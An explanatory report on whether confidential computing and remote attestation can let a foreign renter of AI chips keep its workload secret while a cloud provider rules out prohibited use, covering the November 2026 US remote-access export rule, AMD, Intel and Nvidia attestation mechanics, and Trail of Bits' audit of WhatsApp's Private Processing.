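# Private Computing Rental and Misuse Monitoring: Can a Foreign Renter Keep Its Work Secret While the Provider Rules Out Prohibited Use?

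## Renting AI chips from a provider that the renter does not trust

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on a machine whose owner cannot read the program or its data. Cloud companies offer it so that customers can run sensitive work without having to trust the company's staff. Researchers who study AI regulation have since noticed that the same hardware might also let a customer prove that its hidden program is permitted, if the chip can sign a statement about which program it started.

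Private computing is hard to reconcile with misuse monitoring because a provider that cannot see what a customer runs on its computers also cannot see whether the customer is using them to break the law. The conflict is greatest when the customer is foreign, the computers are built for AI, and a government cares what they are used for.

### The renter, the provider and the outside verifier

Suppose an AI company in one country rents 10,000 AI chips in a data centre in another. An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once, and training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. The American company Nvidia makes the best-known AI chips. The AI company is the renter, the company that runs the machines is the provider, and the code, data and model that the renter runs are its workload.

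The case is invented, but its size is realistic, falling between two real deals described in Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). In the larger deal, the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a cloud company in Japan $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. In the smaller, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 chips of the same generation through a data centre in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. A price index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) put the rent of one B300, a newer Nvidia chip, at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, the 10,000 chips in this case would cost about $1.7 million a day.

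The renter's main fear is theft. It has to bring its trained model to the provider's building, and a model is a large file that somebody can copy. It also brings its training data and the code and settings that make its training work better than a rival's. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an overview of the technology in *Communications of the ACM*, lists what cloud customers worry about: other customers on the same machines, software bugs, data-centre technicians, a provider that does not follow its own privacy rules, and subpoenas in the countries where the cloud operates. A careful provider can reduce the first few risks but can do little about a subpoena, since a court or an intelligence service can compel even an honest company to hand over any data it can read. Tan writes that Chinese companies most likely prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States, because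 the US government has more power to collect intelligence inside its own borders.

The provider fears liability for use that it cannot see. Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor their customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, though according to Tan they have the technical means to do so. That policy is safe for a provider only as long as nobody holds it responsible for what its customers do. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the US House of Representatives by May 2026, would let the US government impose civil and criminal penalties on providers at home and abroad that break its rules on remote use. Providers have also come under milder pressure. In November 2026, Malaysian data-centre operators received advice not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links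 with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a quota requiring 51% of their business to be non-Chinese.

A third party, the outside verifier, wants proof of how the chips are used but holds no machines. The most obvious example is the state that licensed the chips' export. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, described a US agency trying in August to map how Chinese firms legally rent chips overseas, which suggests the agency could see little of this activity. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose to close that gap by making the provider an intermediary between AI companies and regulators. The provider would secure the renter's work against theft, record who used how much computing, verify what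 customers say about their activities, and cut off those who break the rules.

The provider is supposed to guard the renter's secrets while also checking on the renter, whose fees it depends on. An outside verifier therefore has reason to want evidence that the provider could not have made up, and the renter has reason to want protection that the provider could not switch off. Hardware could meet both needs, because the chip maker, a third company, can build in features that neither the renter nor the provider controls.

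### Three ways to rent, and who controls the machine in each

How much a provider can see depends first on what it rents out. Each AI chip sits in a server with a host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs the operating system, loads the data and sends the heavy arithmetic to the AI chips. A common design puts eight AI chips in a server, so the renter's 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 machines. To keep its work secret, the renter has to protect it in both kinds of chip and on the wiring between them.

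Providers often divide a server among several customers using software called a hypervisor. The hypervisor creates virtual machines, each of which looks from the inside like a complete computer with its own operating system. It controls which memory, processor time and devices each virtual machine gets, and in the ordinary design it can also read all of the virtual machine's memory.

The most limited form of rental is access to a model through an interface. The customer sends questions over the internet to a model that someone else has installed, receives answers, and controls none of the code. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer cannot decide what the hardware does. The running case does not fit this form because the renter wants to run its own models and training code. The interface is still a useful comparison because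 the company that operates it can read every request and refuse prohibited ones.

The renter of a virtual machine chooses the operating system and all the software that runs on it, while the provider keeps control of the hypervisor and the physical server. The provider can therefore read the virtual machine's memory while it runs.

The third way is to rent the whole physical machine, known as bare metal. The provider installs no hypervisor, though the renter may install one. Renting whole machines suits a renter of 10,000 chips, which would fill whole servers anyway. The provider loses its easiest view of the workload, but it still owns the building, the power supply and the network cables. It also usually keeps a small management controller on each server that can restart the machine or replace its basic software. Anyone with this much access can try physical methods of reading memory that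 other customers could not.

| Way of renting | Who controls the code | Who controls the hypervisor | Who controls the physical machine | What the provider can read without special hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model through an interface | Operator of the model | Operator or its provider | Operator or its provider | Requests and answers, if it also operates the model |
| Virtual machine | Renter | Provider | Provider | The virtual machine's memory |
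| Whole physical machine | Renter | Renter, if there is one | Provider | Traffic and power use; memory only through physical or management access |

Whoever controls the hypervisor can run monitoring software below the workload, where the workload cannot reach it. The provider controls that layer on a rented virtual machine, while the renter controls it on bare metal. A provider that rents out bare metal and wants to check for misuse must therefore either persuade the renter to run the checking software or rely on what it can measure from outside. AMD and Intel have built their main confidential-computing features for servers around whole virtual machines, so the running example will mostly involve a rented virtual machine.

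### Encryption, hashes, signatures and certificates

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can restore it. Cloud providers already routinely encrypt data on a disk (data at rest) and data moving over a network (data in transit) with keys tied to each customer, as *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* describes. Someone who steals a disk or taps a cable cannot read the data without the keys.

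Conventional encryption does not protect data while a program is using it. A processor ordinarily has to decrypt two numbers before it can add them, and in a conventional server the decrypted copy stays in memory for as long as the program needs it. For the renter, this would make the model readable by the hypervisor throughout weeks or months of training. Confidential computing prevents most of this exposure by having the processor encrypt whatever it sends to memory and decrypt it only inside the chip.

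Besides secrecy, the renter needs to know that the remote machine is running the software it sent, and a checker needs to know the same about the monitoring software. Three older tools make both checks possible.

A hash is a number of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. Two parties can therefore confirm that they hold the same program by comparing hashes. But a provider that has never seen the renter's code cannot use the hash to learn what the code does.

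A digital signature on a message shows that the holder of a secret key signed that exact message. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature does not show that the message is true, and anyone who obtains a leaked secret key can produce signatures as valid as the owner's.

A certificate is a signed statement, from a party that the checker already trusts, that a public key belongs to a certain owner. Certificates can form a chain, in which each one confirms the key that signed the next, and the chain has to rest on a key that people accept without further proof. In confidential computing, that key usually belongs to the chip maker. A renter who does not trust the provider therefore has to trust Nvidia, AMD or Intel instead, which is a lot to ask of a company whose government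 is at odds with Washington.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to stop whoever runs the machine from reading or altering the code and data inside it. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine running inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted to keep the hypervisor from reading it.

In remote attestation, a chip uses its secret key to sign a report containing a hash of the software and settings that a TEE started with. A remote party can check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compare the hash with the one it expected.

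### How much depends on rented chips in late 2026

The United States bars exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but for years the ban did not cover renting them. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," the investor Stephen Wu said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, could lawfully hold the chips while a customer in Shenzhen used them remotely. Chinese firms came to dominate the South-East Asian rental market for such chips, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026).

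Nobody outside the industry knows how much US computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The upper figure is all the computing power that King believes is commercially available to rent worldwide, so it is more a ceiling than an estimate, and King thinks the true figure is near the bottom of the range. A separate simulation by analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, produced a figure of about 1 million, which would raise the computing power available to China by at least 80%. King adds that providers do not seem to share the figure with the US government, if they track it at all.

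In November 2026, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected Washington to tighten its limits on remote use. It cited three people familiar with the matter. According to the version of the story that The Business Times carried on 12 November, one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, and smaller laboratories were considering approaching big providers in South-East Asia. A week later, on 19 November, a US rule took effect that requires licences for supplying large amounts of such computing to Chinese companies from data centres overseas.

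Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, releases a major version about every six months. The Business Times reported on 26 November that the company expects the time between releases to at least double if it is cut off from overseas computing entirely. Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. A rival, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model by the end of the year, but the release may now slip into 2027.

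Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and Moonshot's doubled interval is a company's forecast about itself. Z.AI's model was late before the rule could have had much effect, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chips are therefore one constraint among several. The rental market is still consistent with what the anonymous sources said. The rent of a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, and Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, found Asian data centres trying to rent their capacity to American customers instead.

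So a renter may lose the computing power it needs for its next model, and a provider may lose the customers it built the data centre for. Both would benefit from a technical arrangement that let permitted business continue, if the licensing government accepted it.

### The two claims to be tested

Protecting the renter's privacy is easy if the provider doesn't have to check for misuse, and so is checking for misuse if the renter doesn't need privacy. An honest provider can leave the renter's work private by never looking at it, while a provider that reads everything can check for misuse as thoroughly as its staff and software allow. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that billing records and basic technical data could probably reveal what kind of work a customer was doing and how much computing it used. Answering more detailed questions, such as which data went into a model or whether the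 customer had run a particular safety test, still required direct access to the customer's code and data. They suggested that confidential computing might, with more research, let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their work.

For the 10,000 chips, that hope comes down to two claims which have to hold at the same time:

- **The renter's work stays secret.** The provider controls the building, the servers and the hypervisor, and still cannot learn the renter's code, data or model, apart from whatever the renter has agreed to reveal.
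- **The provider can rule out prohibited use.** It can show, with evidence that an outside verifier would accept, that none of the 10,000 chips did prohibited work during the rental. Perfect evidence about 1,249 of the 1,250 servers would leave eight chips unexplained.

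## What counts as prohibited use, and what evidence each prohibition needs

Whether a provider can rule out prohibited use without seeing the workload depends on what the law prohibits. A ban on renting chips to certain companies requires different evidence from a ban on using chips to design a weapon. Most rules that governments have written or proposed for rented computing fall into one of four kinds or combine several.

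### Four kinds of prohibition

A customer rule limits who may rent. A government might forbid providers to serve companies on a blacklist, or companies headquartered in a certain country. To show that it has complied, the provider needs to know the renter's legal identity, who owns and controls it, and whether it is renting on someone else's behalf. The evidence is in company registers, contracts and bank payments, and almost none of it is in the workload. Attestation does not help much, because a program's hash does not show who owns the renter.

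A quantity rule limits how much computing a customer may have. Some rules limit capacity, meaning the number of operations per second the rented chips could do at full speed. The provider knows this figure because it assigned the chips and bills for them. Other rules limit the total number of operations over time, for which the provider can calculate a ceiling. An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If the 10,000 chips in the running example were H100s, they could do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, whatever program they ran. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double that ceiling. If the customer's limit were 10²⁶ operations, the provider could therefore show compliance for a month's rental from its own records alone.

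An activity rule limits what kind of work the chips do. It might allow a customer to run a finished model but not train a new one, or allow training only up to a set amount of computation. The provider can get some evidence from outside the program, such as power use and network traffic. Stronger evidence requires someone to know what the program does, but it need not be the provider. If an inspector both sides trust has examined the code and published its hash, the provider can compare that hash with the one in the chip's signed report without reading the code. This works best for a program with one narrow job, because a general-purpose program can do different kinds of work depending on the renter's data, while its hash stays the same.

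A purpose rule prohibits work because of what it is for, usually weapons or cyberattacks. The evidence of purpose is mostly in the content, which includes the questions people put to a model, its answers and its training data. Even the full content may not be enough. A program that searches software for security holes works the same way for a company testing its own product as for an intruder, and the difference lies in who owns the software and what happens to the results. Monitoring software that reads content inside the protected environment can therefore catch some misuse, but the content is as ambiguous as it would be for a human reader.

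| Kind of rule | Example | Evidence of compliance | Sight of the workload needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | No companies with headquarters in a listed country | Ownership records, contracts, payments | None |
| Quantity | No more than a set capacity | Number and type of chips, length of rental | None |
| Activity | No training above a set total of computing | The computing used for each model, and knowledge of what the program does | Some, mostly of the code |
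| Purpose | No weapons design or cyberattacks | Requests, answers and training data, with facts about the people involved | The most, and it may not be enough |

### The US rule of November 2026

The most important rule for the running example is mainly a customer rule joined to a quantity rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, published it on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. Its stated aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to bring the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for artificial intelligence, under a presidential order.)

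The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a company headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, and the data centre can be anywhere in the world. Group D:5 covers the countries under a US arms embargo, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea.

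"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* uses a consistent conversion, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips, and fewer of any faster chip.

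The renter's 10,000 chips would total at least 158 million TPP, about thirteen times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 newer chips in Indonesia are, according to Tan, too few to train a new leading model. Counted at the H100's rate, they would still total about three times the threshold, so the rule covers much work well below the frontier. The Bureau justifies the rule by citing the danger of both training and running advanced models.

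If the renter's ultimate parent is in China, the chips need a licence whatever the renter plans to do with them. The duty to apply continues after the chips reach the data centre. A data centre that bought its chips for European customers needs a licence if it later begins supplying Chinese customers in significant volume. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't obtain one may face export restrictions in future.

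Officials will review licence applications case by case. Technical evidence about the workload might help a Chinese renter at this stage, because an applicant could offer it as a reason to grant the licence. But a signed report from a chip cannot remove the need for a licence.

The rule also has one exemption that depends on what the chips are used for. The remote-access provision requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. Ownership records and a chip count could satisfy the rest of the rule, but a provider that relies on this exemption must be able to show that its customer's chips really run a recommender. Billing records will not prove that, so the provider needs evidence about the work itself, which the customer may want to keep secret.

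The Bureau of Industry and Security cites weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation as reasons for the rule, but the customer's purpose is not part of the test for a licence. The remote-access provision would cover a Chinese hospital group renting 1,000 H100s to read X-rays but not a Norwegian company renting 100,000 to attack power grids, although other laws would apply to the Norwegian company. The Bureau has in effect used the customer's nationality and the amount of computing as stand-ins for dangerous purposes, which are much harder to check.

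Some of the surrounding provisions depend on where the chips go. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if certain reports are made to the government. The Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

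### Due diligence and the rule's weak points

Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers and find out whether anybody in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. How much they must find out depends partly on how US export law defines "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials may infer knowledge when somebody has wilfully avoided the facts, so a provider cannot protect itself by declining to ask who owns its customer.

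Confidential computing does not interfere with this duty, because the provider can do the same customer checks as before. The provider still signs the contract, receives the money and can refuse access to the chips until the customer has explained who owns it.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the rule "an important step" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster is more critical, saying the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The Bureau had issued an opinion in 2009, and repeated it in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on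 Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A provider that relied on those opinions may now have to argue about whether it broke the law.

The threshold could still change. The Commerce Department issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which let it skip much of the normal process (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way the rule adds up capacity across sites as key subjects for comment.

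A more basic difficulty for enforcement is that a licensing system works through companies that apply for licences. Nanos, Patel and Sherman write in *No Red Flags* (2026) that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Due diligence by an honest data centre cannot account for chips that left the legal market before reaching it. For remote access, the Bureau depends on providers to investigate customers whose business they want, and as King found, providers do not seem to have been telling the US government how much computing they rent to China.

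### Earlier duties to identify customers and report training

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would also have required those cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting duties. The proposed identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

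The Bureau of Industry and Security's broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) followed in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up worldwide licensing, with a quota of 790 million TPP for each country in a large middle group. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

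Customer identification has survived in narrower forms. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, requires recipients of certain chips in China to screen the people who use them remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill with penalties for providers, was still pending in early December, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation.

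The European Union's AI Act has a comparable reporting duty, but it falls on the model's developer, who must notify the European Commission if a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. This is an activity rule, and it measures something different from the American threshold. A renter with exactly 760 H100s would be at the American threshold from its first day, but would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations with the chips running at 40% of full speed, and might never come near that total.

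### Three hard cases

Suppose the company that rents the 10,000 chips is registered in Singapore but belongs to a group in Beijing. In principle, the American rule covers this case because it goes by where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, but applying the same test to chip sales caused problems. The Bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a sale to a Chinese group's subsidiary needs a licence wherever the subsidiary is, but an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let some sales through without one, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap.

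A company is harder to judge if it has no formal parent in China but may still be acting for somebody there. Megaspeed, which Grunewald describes as nominally Singaporean with deep ties to China, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers that it meant to rent to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Megaspeed was a provider in those deals, but a renter's identity can be just as unclear. Investigators would need records of ownership, money and instructions to decide who controls such a company. Inspecting the workload would not be enough, because the provider might find a model trained on Chinese text, which companies all over the world use.

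If the law caps the total computing used to train a model, a training run split between providers could exceed the cap even though each provider correctly reports that its own share was below it. A run can be split for ordinary commercial reasons, for instance because no single data centre has 10,000 chips free. A provider that could see the code might notice the program exchanging results with a second site, but it still could not verify how much computing the second site had done. Somebody would have to add up the shares, which would require the providers to report each customer's use to a common register. The register would need the customer's identity, the number of chips, the dates, and a way of telling which jobs belong to the same model. Only the last of these would require information from inside the program.

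The American rule partly addresses this by counting capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls run by one operator easily fit that description. It is less clear whether it covers sites run by two unrelated providers that rent to the same customer, when only the customer's own software connects them.

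In the last case, the model is lawful when the renter trains it, but months later somebody fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on a small set of examples) to be good at breaking into computer networks. Even if the provider had read every line of code and every document during the original training, it would have found nothing prohibited, because the prohibited purpose did not yet exist. The fine-tuning may also happen on other machines, where the provider can't see it.

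If the fine-tuning does take place on the rented chips, reading the workload becomes useful. The provider would see from the training examples that somebody was teaching the model to attack computers. It might not be able to tell why, since a security firm that wants to find holes before criminals do would use many of the same examples. Computing thresholds are also of little use against fine-tuning. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning for a single skill usually takes far less. The provider of the original 10,000 chips could at most certify that the training it hosted was lawful at the time.

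## How confidential computing and attestation work

The renter in the running example can send its model to the provider's data centre as an encrypted file and keep the key. Neither the provider nor the renter's own program can use the file without the key. Before releasing it, the renter wants evidence that the machine receiving it is running the renter's software and that the provider cannot read the machine's memory. The steps below follow one of the 1,250 servers from power-on until it receives the key.

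### Starting the processor and measuring the virtual machine

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. An AMD server processor contains a second, much smaller processor, the Secure Processor, which starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware (the built-in software that operates a device). AMD burns secret values into every chip during manufacture, according to the technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). The Secure Processor derives the chip's attestation key from those secrets and from the version numbers of its firmware. The chip therefore signs its reports with a different key after a firmware update, so a checker can reject reports from versions with known flaws.

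To start a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor hands its initial contents to the Secure Processor one page (a small block of memory) at a time. For each page, the Secure Processor updates a running hash:

new hash = SHA-384(previous hash, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard formula that produces a 384-bit hash. Each step includes the result of the previous one, so the final value, called the measurement, depends on the order and addresses of the pages as well as their contents.

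In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small temporary disk used during start-up, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's initial state. It does not cover anything the machine loads afterwards, such as programs on its main disk. Developers can extend the checks to much of this later software by putting the main disk's hash on the temporary disk, so that the measured software checks the main disk's contents before running them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a system that runs AI features on private messages, describes a similar series of checks that continues down to the individual application.

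The Secure Processor also generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit through which the processor reads and writes memory. The hypervisor never has this key, so it can read only encrypted data. Encryption alone would not stop a provider from swapping two encrypted pages or restoring an old copy of one. The processor therefore keeps a table of which page belongs to which virtual machine and checks it when software uses the memory.

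*SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a study of the confidential virtual machines that large clouds sell, describes Intel's equivalent. Intel's TDX module measures the virtual machine's firmware and initial configuration before launch. It also provides four registers to which software can add hashes later, as it loads the kernel, the start-up options and other programs. A separate Intel program in its own protected area checks the resulting record and signs it with a key that Intel has certified. AMD's launch measurement has no such registers for later events. But Intel's registers are only as reliable as the software that fills them, because they won't show a program that was never recorded.

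### Bringing the AI chips into the protected area

The protections described so far cover only the host processor, but most of the renter's work will run on the eight AI chips beside it. Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in the newer Blackwell generation. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the host. Nvidia has published few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it on an H100 by tracing Nvidia's drivers and intercepting their messages.

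As the AI chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of its firmware. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, then agrees on a shared secret with a small processor on the AI chip. Both use the secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic between them. The AI chip cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area of memory, from which the AI chip fetches and decrypts it. The contents of the driver's commands and memory transfers are encrypted both in the shared area and on the wires to the AI chip. But Gu and colleagues found that most of the bookkeeping information sent with the commands was unencrypted, so an attacker could follow the commands' progress and perhaps change their order. The timing of large transfers could also reveal their size.

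Data in the AI chip's own memory is unencrypted, and Nvidia relies on a firewall to stop the host from reaching it. When Gu and colleagues scanned the chip's control registers from the host in confidential mode, 99.78% of their reads returned zero. But 1,042 locations still returned values, and the researchers could not determine the purpose of every one. They have asked Nvidia to explain them.

Each Nvidia chip has its own secret key, certified by Nvidia, and produces its own signed report. The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A checking program inside the confidential virtual machine fetches the report and its certificates, checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been withdrawn, and compares the hashes with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The virtual machine should send work to the AI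 chip only if all the hashes match.

This checking program links the two reports because it is part of the software that the host processor measured. A renter who sees the expected measurement in AMD's or Intel's report therefore knows that the virtual machine was set up to check its AI chips. In Meta's system, the virtual machine shuts down if the check fails. The virtual machine can also bundle the AI chip's report with its own (Gloria Z, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, 2026). An outside verifier would probably want the bundle, since it may not know the renter's checking program well enough to rely on it.

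The eight AI chips also exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. On Hopper chips, this traffic is unencrypted. Meta accepts the risk for now, arguing that NVLink is very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping it. Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink, and a provider can divide eight of them into groups of one, two or four for different customers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two such groups side by side on one server of Nvidia B300s, and each virtual machine could see only its own chips.

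They also found that no signed report covers the provider-side software that configures the switches connecting the chips, or its routing tables. This software decides where the chips' traffic can go. A customer can verify each chip's report and see that the links are working, but a renter that uses several Blackwell chips together still has to trust the provider with this software.

### Checking the report and releasing the keys

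The renter now contacts the virtual machine and sends it a random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for an encrypted connection. It then asks the Secure Processor for a signed report, supplying up to 64 bytes of its own data to include. It uses this space for a hash that covers the random number and the public half of the connection key. On AMD's hardware, the complete report is about one kilobyte long. Asad and colleagues list the checks that follow, which come down to these:

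1. The renter checks the certificates. AMD's root key certifies a signing key for each family of processors, which in turn certifies the individual chip's attestation key. The renter should keep its own copy of the root key, because somebody on the network could supply a false one.
2. It makes sure that AMD has not revoked any of the certificates.
3. It verifies the signature on the report.
4. It compares the measurement with the one it expects.
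5. It confirms that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging, which would let the host look inside, is off.
6. It looks for its random number and the connection key. Without the random number, somebody could present an old report.

The renter calculates the expected measurement from its own copy of the software. That copy has to match the software being launched byte for byte, because even a different timestamp inside a file would change the result. A renter can also sign the expected measurement beforehand and have AMD's Secure Processor cancel any launch that does not match it.

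If every check succeeds, the renter opens the encrypted connection. Only the virtual machine has the secret half of the connection key, so the connection ends inside the protected memory, and the provider can relay the traffic but not read it. The renter then sends the keys that decrypt the model and data.

In a large deployment, a separate service would do the checking. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns this job to a key-release authority, which stores the approved measurements and gives out a model's key only to a workload with matching evidence. The provider has no access to the keys or the decrypted model, but it can still switch the machine off, because none of these technologies guarantees that the work will run. In the running example, the renter could operate the authority itself from its own country, and the authority would need to check 1,250 virtual machines and 10,000 AI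 chips.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine chip of a given type and firmware version started a virtual machine with exactly the measured contents. It also proves that the virtual machine supplied the data in the 64-byte field. Both proofs hold only if the chip works correctly and nobody else has its signing key.

Attestation does not prove that the software is harmless. As Asad and colleagues write, "The measurement is an identity, not a behavioural assertion." If the software has a back door, its measurement will still be accurate and its report valid. Somebody has to examine the software and decide whether its measurement belongs on the approved list.

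A report also does not prove that the software stays unaltered after launch. If an attacker breaks into the virtual machine later, the launch measurement remains the same. Intel's additional registers can record later events, but they may not record an attacker exploiting a flaw in a running program. Requesting a new report with a new random number proves that the virtual machine is still responding, but its programs could have changed since launch.

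The attestation report also doesn't give the machine's location. AMD's report usually identifies the individual chip, though a provider can use an alternative key that identifies only the cloud company. Locating a machine from its chip's identity requires a reliable record of where each chip is. Meta keeps a public log of the processors it has authorised for its system, so a genuine AMD chip in someone else's building should not pass as one of Meta's.

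Finally, a report covers only one virtual machine and the AI chips that machine has checked. This hardly matters to the renter, whose secrets are safe if it sends keys only to machines that pass, but the provider has to account for all 1,250 servers.

### Gaps in the measurement: the WhatsApp audit

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Some AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, need more computing power than a phone has. For these features, Meta's Private Processing sends the messages to confidential virtual machines with AMD processors and Nvidia H100s. The phone checks a signed report before sending anything. Before the launch, Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits examine the design. The firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems found in twelve weeks of work, eight of them high-severity.

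Several of the serious problems involved information that the report did not cover or that the phone did not check properly. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the virtual machine loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. Someone inside Meta could have used those settings to make the virtual machine run extra code, such as code to copy every message, and the phone would still have accepted the report. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain.

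The measurement also left out the tables in which the hypervisor describes the available hardware to the virtual machine. Whoever controlled the hypervisor could have used false tables to give a fake device access to protected memory. Meta changed the start-up software so that tampering with the tables now changes the measurement.

The phone's checks on reports had two flaws. The phone got the firmware version from the firmware itself, so compromised firmware could have supplied a false one. It now reads the version from AMD's signed certificate. The phone also did not send a random number, so an attacker who had broken into one virtual machine could have kept using its old report to impersonate Meta's system. Every report now includes a number from the current connection.

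Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems before the launch and partly resolved four. The other eight were low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were in how Meta used the hardware, not in the basic idea, but it expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

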